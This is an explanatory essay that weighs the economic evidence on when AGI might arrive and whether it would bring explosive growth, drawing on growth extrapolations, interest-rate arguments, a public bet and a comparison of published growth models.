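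The tests are good evidence that computers had not started an economic acceleration by 2015. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because the model assumes that the ease of replacing people with machines stays constant. Under that assumption, capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off, which gives plenty of warning. But AGI could make machines a much closer substitute for people within a few years. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, labor stops being scarce after about three years, so an economist extrapolating capital's share from earlier data would have expected nothing unusual.

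### Extrapolating from very long-run growth

A much longer record points to an earlier date. World output grew by a small fraction of 1 percent a year for most of human history and now grows by about 3 percent. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In the model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, but growth is subject to random shocks. The model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047.

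Infinite output is impossible, but the model also implies very fast growth before that date. In a simplified version without shocks, where the growth rate is proportional to the square root of output, growth *T* years before the explosion is 2/*T* with continuous compounding. If the explosion comes in 2047, growth passes 10 percent in 2026 and 30 percent in 2039. This version gives growth of more than 9 percent for 2025, three times the actual rate. Random shocks can explain some of the gap, but world growth has not sped up for more than half a century. The figures for ancient output are also rough guesses.

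Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth offers an explanation for why economic growth accelerated for so long and then stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback loop ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into more machines.

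If Davidson is right, the extrapolation depends on when AI arrives, so it cannot be used to infer that date. Someone who accepts 30 percent growth in 2039 and expects it to come eight years after AGI would infer AGI in 2031, while someone who expects no gap would infer 2039. The data since 10,000 BCE do not show whether AI will be able to replace workers by either year. They are better evidence against the view that growth cannot rise tenfold, since it has done so before.

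### The argument from interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be better informed than an extrapolation. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that interest rates show what investors expect from AI. They developed the argument that November in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. It concerns real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation, and it has five premises:

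1. Transformative AI would either raise world growth above 30 percent a year or cause human extinction.
2. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise, especially on loans that run past the expected date.
4. Bond prices reflect the information that investors have.
5. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years are low.

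Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or financial markets are badly underestimating it.

The size of the effect comes from a standard formula,

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *θ* is 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. *GATE*'s planner follows the same rule when deciding how much to save.

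That 31 percent applies only while growth is explosive and only if people are sure it will happen. For a 30-year bond, the effect of a mere possibility is much smaller. Suppose consumption per person grows by 1 percent a year until 2046, and that investors see some chance of 30 percent growth in each of the following ten years. With the same values of *ρ* and *θ*, a bond bought in 2026 would have these yields:

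| Chance of explosive growth from 2046 | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 10.9% |

The yield rises slowly at first because investors value the bond mostly for the futures in which they are not rich. A 20 percent chance of extinction before the bond matures would have a similar effect, raising the yield by about 0.8 points. Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth nearly certain, but weak evidence that they put its probability below 20 percent.

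Chow and colleagues compared growth forecasts with bond yields across many countries to test whether growth expectations affect interest rates. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. This positive relationship supports the argument, but expected growth explained less than a tenth of the variation in most of the comparisons. The data also cover only ordinary growth rates, far below 30 percent.

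### Who gains, who trades and what people fear

The formula assumes that everyone shares in growth. If AI made the owners of capital rich and cut wages, people who rely on wages would want to save more, and their savings could push interest rates down. Caleb Maresca modeled such a case in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero.

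Chow and colleagues considered models in which people face different income risks. In those models, faster growth still raises interest rates as long as it does not make individual incomes much riskier. Korinek and Suh's scenarios, where wages collapse as output grows rapidly, suggest that AGI could violate that condition. This seems to be the most serious objection, since it applies even if investors forecast AI perfectly.

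The fourth premise requires that someone can profit from correcting a wrong price. An investor who expects explosive growth in 2046 gains little from collecting then, because money will matter less to people who are already rich. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the January 2023 argument, added that nobody pays analysts to find out whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 10 percent.

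The reply is that investors can profit much earlier, when other investors change their minds. In the example above, the 30-year bond would lose 46 percent of its value if the market's probability of explosive growth rose from zero to 50 percent. Anyone who had bet against the bond could then collect. But they might have to wait many years for others to agree, and few investors can hold a losing position that long. The reply is also weaker for extinction than for growth, because other investors may never come to expect extinction in time for anyone to profit.

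The risk of a catastrophe short of extinction lowers interest rates, because people who fear losing their jobs or living through a war save more. Uncertainty about growth also encourages saving. In the version of the formula that includes this uncertainty, the rate falls by *θ*²/2 times the variance of growth. If *θ* is one, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points would lower the rate by half a point. Rates could therefore be low because investors expect AI to change a great deal but do not know whether they will benefit.

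Stock prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. The company that builds AGI may not be listed on a stock exchange, and a government might seize its profits.

### Interest rates and AI news in 2026

At the end of May 2026, inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2 percent above inflation, according to *Wall Street is quietly betting on AI to beat inflation* (Etzioni, 2026). This is the rate the formula gives for ordinary growth. Klein points out that it is also lower than the rate at the start of the 1990s productivity boom.

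However, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. To see whether AI was responsible, they added up the changes in four estimates of that rate over the three days around each of 26 releases of major AI models. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and most of it remains unexplained.

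Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied a longer period around each release. In the July 2026 version, which covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not rise significantly around the other 13. Most of the release dates also appear in Christensen and Rudebusch's study, so the two results are not independent.

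Taken literally, the simple model behind the interest-rate argument implies that each release lowered either investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth. It is hard to believe that better AI made investors that much more pessimistic.

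Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations. Investors may expect the gains to go to other people, as in Maresca's model. Rich households may save much of what they earn from AI stocks. Faster growth could also make US government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default did not move as this would suggest. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, optimism about AI first raises interest rates by increasing investment, but rates end up lower once the economy has accumulated more capital. A Reuters columnist has argued that AI investment and hopes of higher productivity are already pushing rates up.

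The same evidence has led to opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", based on an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. By 2026, Andrews and Farboodi had concluded that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because few things other than its arrival could make AI news move government bonds.

Neither answer gives a date for AGI. A 20 percent chance of explosive growth from 2046 would add 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield in the example, less than the rise since 2020 that economists cannot explain. AGI that spread slowly would affect consumption, and therefore interest rates, even less. But given current rates, it is unlikely that most investors confidently expect explosive growth with widely shared gains in the next few decades.

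### A bet on 15 percent growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms of a bet made in August 2026 by economists, AI researchers and others. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) specifies that MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 percent above the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier. Because growth is measured from this peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 90 and then recovered to 104 within a year, it would have grown by almost 16 percent but be only 4 percent above its peak. The bet also counts only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include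 AI systems in the population.

Each dollar on fast growth wins four dollars or loses one. If the probability of fast growth is *p*, the average gain is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

which is zero when *p* is 20 percent. MacAskill's side should therefore believe that the probability is above 20 percent, and Moll's side that it is below. The figure marks a boundary between their views, and neither side has to hold it. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gave different stakes and named other participants, but the odds were still four to one.

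The break-even probability is higher if a dollar is worth less to the bettors after an economic boom. With *θ* at one, it rises to 22 percent if they would be 15 percent richer when growth passed the threshold, and to 33 percent if they would be twice as rich. This matters less for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity. The bettors have to trust each other to pay, since nobody holds the money in the meantime.

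A similar bet runs longer and has a higher threshold. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043.

A 20 percent chance of fast growth by 2033, even if accurate, is compatible with many different probabilities of AGI by then. If only AGI could produce such growth, the probability of AGI would be between 20 and 100 percent. If weaker AI could also produce it, the probability of AGI could be below 20 percent. For example, it could be 10 percent if the chance of fast growth were 60 percent with AGI and about 16 percent without it.

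The result of the bet will not show when AGI arrived either. In the earlier example where AGI arrives at the start of 2032, MacAskill's side would win if adoption took five years. If adoption took 25 years, growth would never reach 15 percent, and Moll's side would win in early 2034, when the last figures for 2033 come out.

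## Why economists and AI modelers get different gaps

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider annual growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. Moll has also bet against 15 percent growth by the end of 2033. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, think explosive growth could occur in a wide range of scenarios and are puzzled by economists who confidently rule it out. Both pairs expect very capable AI, so much of their disagreement must come from other assumptions.

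### Five models compared

| | *GATE* | Korinek and Suh | Korinek and colleagues (Anthropic Institute) | Jones and Tonetti | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | More tasks as computing grows, eventually all | Every task after 5 or 20 years | Affects 20 to 50% of tasks by 2030 | Takes over tasks at the historical pace or faster | Makes 4.6% of tasks cheaper |
| Physical work | Included, without separate robots | Left out | Included, but AI cannot do it | Included | Included, but mostly out of AI's reach |
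| Elasticity across tasks | About 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Not needed |
| Adoption | Once there are enough chips | Once there is enough capital | S-shaped curve | When a machine is cheaper than a person | 23% of exposed tasks in ten years |
| Capital supply | Planner invests, but building chips faster costs more | Households choose, eventually 56% of output | Rises 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price | Grows with the economy | Left out of the TFP figure |
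| Research feedback | Chips and software only | None in the basic model | Small | Automation and ideas speed each other up | None |
| Horizon | Past full automation | Past AGI | 2030 | More than 75 years | Ten years |
| Implied gap | Growth passes 20% before AGI, and 30% before AGI or at about the same time | Growth passes 10% at least 2 years before AGI, if AGI takes 5 years | None defined | Growth passes 10% about 20 years before full automation, if all machines improve as fast as computers | None defined |

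In all three models that include full automation, growth can exceed 10 percent before AI does everything. The long positive gaps come from other work, such as Sytsma's simulations, where computing hardware is scarce, and the survey of economists, who expected adoption to take decades. GATE and the basic model in Korinek and Suh leave out the years firms need to reorganize, so their negative gaps are not evidence that firms will reorganize quickly.

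A model can have a large negative gap even if fast growth comes late. Jones and Tonetti's gap is the most negative in the table, but growth in their model doesn't pass 10 percent until around 2040, much later than in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario.

The models also don't divide neatly between economists and AI specialists. Anton Korinek co-wrote both the model with Suh and the Anthropic Institute's, and Charles Jones co-wrote both the Anthropic Institute's and the one with Tonetti. The models' results range from 2.4 percent growth to growth without limit, mostly because they make different assumptions about AI and cover different lengths of time.

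The elasticity across tasks, which economists often emphasize, varies less than the results do. As shown earlier, the pace of automation affects growth more than the choice of elasticity does within the published range. Potlogea and Ho report that growth in GATE usually still accelerates greatly in the first five years even with much more severe bottlenecks, although AI investment is also far higher in the model than in reality.

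None of the five models has a separate forecast for robots. In GATE, more computing eventually automates physical work along with everything else, while in the Anthropic Institute's model AI never does physical work. Someone who expects good robots to arrive ten years after good software would have to change both models.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the lowest estimate of the five. It comes from multiplying four numbers:

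0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP. Firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI cuts the labor cost of these tasks by 27 percent, and labor accounts for 53.5 percent of their value, so their total cost falls by 14.4 percent. Saving 14.4 percent on 4.6 percent of the economy raises TFP by 0.66 percent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

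*Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the MIT Stone Center, shows these inputs alongside those of Korinek and colleagues and those of Aghion and Bunel, whose estimate from the same formula is ten times higher.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 23% | 50% | 60% |
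| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 55% (0.80 in logarithms) |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 13.4% in six years |

Aghion and Bunel estimate a gain ten times as large as Acemoglu's because they use higher values for three inputs that are multiplied together. Their task share is 3 times his, their share of profitable uses is 2.2 times his, and their cost saving is 1.5 times his. With Acemoglu's task share and their other inputs, the gain would be 2.3 percent.

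All three inputs should rise as AI improves, because a more capable system can help with more tasks, is worth using on more of them, and saves more each time. The disagreement is therefore partly about AI progress, even though the formula has no variable for it.

Suppose a forecaster tried to describe AGI with Acemoglu's formula by assuming that AI could do every task, that firms used it for all of them, and that labor costs fell to zero. The formula would give

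1 × 1 × 1 × 0.535 = 0.535

or 53.5 percent. Spread over ten years, that is only 4.4 percent a year. No choice of the first three inputs can give a higher result, because none of them can exceed 100 percent.

This limit comes from the approximation, which is accurate only for small cost savings. If costs fell by 53.5 percent, the same spending would buy 2.15 times as much, so productivity would rise by 115 percent. The formula also leaves out growth from building more machines, which is the main source of growth after AGI in most models. So neither Acemoglu's 0.66 percent nor Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent can serve as a forecast of growth after AGI.

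### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas don't rely on such a formula. They accept that a standard textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace labor, and they say that nothing in growth theory keeps growth below 10 percent. They were responding to predictions such as that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could raise growth to around 10 or 15 percent a year. For double-digit growth to happen within 10 to 15 years, they argue, five assumptions must all hold:

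1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

**Fast automation.** Surveys of AI use support Moll and Imas so far, since US workers estimate that generative AI saves them only 2.2 percent of their work hours. But growth could reach double digits by 2041 without unusually fast adoption if AGI came early and greatly increased output. In the earlier example where AGI arrives in 2032 and eventually makes output ten times larger, growth passes 10 percent in 2039 even though adoption takes 25 years.

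Catalini and colleagues argue that automation might stay slow even as AI improves, because people have to check its work. They note that the first popular AI products produced output people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Longer and riskier work takes longer to check. If checking a task takes a person a fifth as long as doing it, AI can raise that person's output at most fivefold, however fast the AI works. Automating junior jobs would also leave fewer people with the experience to check work later.

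However, firms may decide not to check. Catalini and colleagues expect many to find this profitable because others would bear part of the cost of errors. Measured output could then grow rapidly while much of it was faulty. A shortage of human checkers might therefore delay the benefits of AI more than it delays the growth date.

**Spending on what AI automates.** GDP growth is an average of the growth of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on them. Suppose people spend half their money on automated goods, whose output grows 30 percent a year, and half on everything else, which grows 2 percent. GDP grows by

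0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16 percent

If the elasticity of substitution between automated and slow-growing goods is 0.5, spending shifts toward the slow-growing goods. After nine years, only 10 percent of spending goes to automated goods, and GDP growth has fallen to 4.8 percent, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. Moll and Imas suggest that spending could shift to, for example, messy jobs, goods that people value for human contact, and scarce physical inputs.

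The example keeps the list of automated goods fixed. Coey objects to a related feature of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve all tasks in the same general way. He expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks because those are the most profitable to automate. As the share of spending on goods made by people rises from 50 to 90 percent, the profit from automating them rises too. This objection is convincing for repair work or nursing, if robots can do them. It is less convincing for live concerts or land, where people pay partly for the scarcity.

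Spending on AI has recently risen as its price has fallen. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that in 2024 and 2025, US spending on AI computing grew more than 2.4-fold a year while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than 21-fold, so the price of a unit of AI work fell by almost 90 percent a year. By contrast, computers as a whole took a smaller share of business income as they became cheaper. But the AI figures include training and research, which investors largely finance, so they are weak evidence of how consumers will respond once AI work is abundant.

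**Buyers and investment.** With 3.5 units of capital for each unit of yearly output and 5 percent depreciation, growth of 10 percent a year requires investing

(0.10 + 0.05) × 3.5 = 52.5 percent of output

By the same calculation, the economy would have to invest about 25 percent of output to grow 2 percent a year, and 33 percent to grow 4.5 percent, the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline. Double-digit growth would therefore require far more investment unless AI made capital more productive. If the economy needed only 1.5 units of capital per unit of annual output, as it would with machine workers that cost $10,000 each, investing 22.5 percent of output would be enough. Whether double-digit growth would require unprecedented investment therefore depends on the price of machine workers, which nobody knows yet.

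Finding buyers is probably a smaller problem over 10 to 15 years than over two or three. Even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, total labor income barely changes, so demand would depend mainly on how quickly the owners of capital spent or invested their extra income. Lower interest rates and government transfers could raise demand, but governments might act too late or too cautiously.

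A cyberattack that stops production for a week lowers that year's GDP by up to 2 percent, but growth rebounds the next year if production returns to normal. To keep an economy that would otherwise grow by 12 percent a year below 10 percent for a decade, the losses would have to increase every year until they reached almost a fifth of output. GDP also doesn't subtract the value of destroyed data or equipment, and repairs add to it. Cyberattacks seem more likely to delay growth indirectly, by making firms and regulators unwilling to let AI run important systems, which would slow automation.

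**Automated research.** Not every model requires this assumption for double-digit growth. Korinek and Suh's model, GATE and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario all reach it with little or no contribution from research outside AI. Automated research would make double-digit growth more likely, partly by making robots and chips cheaper, but cheap enough machine workers could produce it without automated research.

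Coey thinks existing models may underestimate the research effect. Jones and Tonetti treat all ideas as one stock, so in their model AI cannot improve itself faster than it improves everything else. They also base their research parameters on past data, but AI might change those parameters by helping scientists combine earlier findings and choose better experiments. Coey concedes that it is much easier to suggest such changes than to model them. Davidson and colleagues' network model does separate AI research from other research, and growth can explode in it.

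If each of the five assumptions had a 70 percent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all held would be 17 percent. If automated research weren't required, it would be 24 percent, and if cyber incidents also mattered only by slowing automation, it would be 34 percent. The assumptions are probably not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would also automate other work sooner. The list gives good reasons to doubt double-digit growth by 2041, but it doesn't by itself show that such growth is extremely unlikely.

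### Erdil and Besiroglu's conditional argument

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered a longer period in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which reviews three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. The arguments in favor differ in how long the growth would last:

- **More workers find more ideas.** If the economy can produce AI workers, then labor, capital and technology all grow with output, and growth can keep accelerating.
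- **The workforce grows quickly.** Even without new ideas, AI workers could multiply fast enough for explosive growth.
- **Automation itself raises output.** Moving many tasks from people to machines in a few years causes a surge, which ends when there is nothing left to automate.

Of the three arguments, only the one about ideas depends on automated research, so Moll and Imas would still need to answer the other two even if they are right that research will remain slow.

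According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, the workforce argument holds even at today's computing prices. If running an AI took about as much computing as the human brain, owners of AI workers could earn enough to keep buying more, and the effective workforce would grow by more than 10 percent a year. But the cost of running a suitable AI is very uncertain. If it took a hundred times as much computing as the brain, an AI worker might cost more than it earned.

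Erdil and Besiroglu weigh these arguments against obstacles such as regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. They find most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but think regulation could restrict growth. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labor, but that high confidence in it is not justified.

That conclusion depends on what AI can do, while Moll and Imas's is about a period of time. Both could be right if AI cannot replace most workers until the late 2030s. They would conflict if it could do so by 2030, because Moll and Imas would then expect growth to take at least another 6 to 11 years to pass 10 percent. When Potlogea and Ho criticize overconfident skeptics, they mean people who give less than a 1 percent chance that growth above 30 percent a year is possible by the end of the century. Moll and Imas explicitly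 make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so the criticism is not about their claim.

### Erdil's later dates

Erdil's estimates show that someone can expect fast growth after AGI without expecting AGI soon. In the November 2026 podcast debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert.

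His earlier median date for US growth above 5 percent, given in the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, was 2055 to 2060. He thought AI was improving slowly at common sense, acting independently and physical work, and that these abilities might be harder to automate than mathematics or programming. The two estimates concern different events, but if full automation quickly raises growth above 5 percent, he now expects that growth at least 15 years earlier than he did before.

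Erdil's median for full automation is near the end of the period that Moll and Imas consider. If growth passes 10 percent by the time automation is complete, as it does in GATE, a 2040 median implies at least a 50 percent chance of such growth by 2040. Moll and Imas call that extremely unlikely. A forecaster who doubts that AGI is close can still disagree strongly with them about growth.

### Definitions, measurements and the past

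Different definitions of AGI and different growth thresholds explain many of the differences between published gaps, but little of the dispute over growth. Amodei and Moll both mean GDP growth, and a number like 10 percent is hard to misunderstand.

More of the dispute concerns quantities that people can measure. These include AI spending and output (which Korinek and McKelvey estimate), the share of work hours that AI saves, the cost of a robot that can replace a worker, and the time needed to build a chip factory. The models are sensitive to all of these quantities, so better figures would narrow the range of results considerably. Other important quantities will remain unknown until AI is much better, such as how people spend their money when most work costs almost nothing, or how quickly firms adopt an AI that needs no human help.

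The remaining disagreement is about whether past growth is a guide to an economy with AGI, and argument has done little to resolve it. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially estimated 5 percent and the median AI expert 25 percent. After they exchanged arguments, with rewards for explaining them well, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments about AI, and their forecasts did not converge either.

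Matt Clancy, the skeptical economist who wrote the article, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people mostly keep the beliefs they started with. Even after seeing fairly strong evidence, the groups would still disagree. Suppose both saw evidence that was three times as likely in a world where fast growth was coming as in one where it wasn't. Someone who initially gave fast growth a 5 percent chance should move to 14 percent, and someone who began at 25 percent should move to 50 percent.

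History supports more than one starting belief. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that acceleration is something of a historical norm, since growth sped up after the invention of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. He also noted that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. Skeptics reply that growth at the technological frontier has never risen by more than a few percentage points. A rise from 3 to 30 percent is tenfold, like a rise from 0.3 to 3 percent, but it adds 27 percentage points instead of 2.7.

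Catch-up growth is a useful precedent for growth with AGI because countries that caught up did so largely by building kinds of machines and factories that already existed. An economy with AGI could also grow this way, without new technology. But the countries that caught up could buy equipment from abroad and sell to richer customers, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Moll and Imas's advice to think in levels also relies on experience. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and expect most people to find a tenfold increase absurd. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but what seems absurd depends on what people have lived through. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, the Foundation for American Innovation's critique of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, cites the historian Ian Morris's point that ordinary growth of 3.5 percent a year would make the world economy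 about 30 times larger in a century, which would require profound changes in how people use resources. At 30 percent a year, the same increase would take 13 years.

Machines have never done most of the scarce work in any economy, so people have to judge how well past growth predicts growth in an economy where they do. Among people who assume the same AI capabilities, differences in this judgment probably explain more of the disagreement than any single parameter does. That fits the survey of economists, who disagreed mostly about growth within each AI scenario. Differences between the published models, however, depend more on how much work they assume is automated and how quickly.
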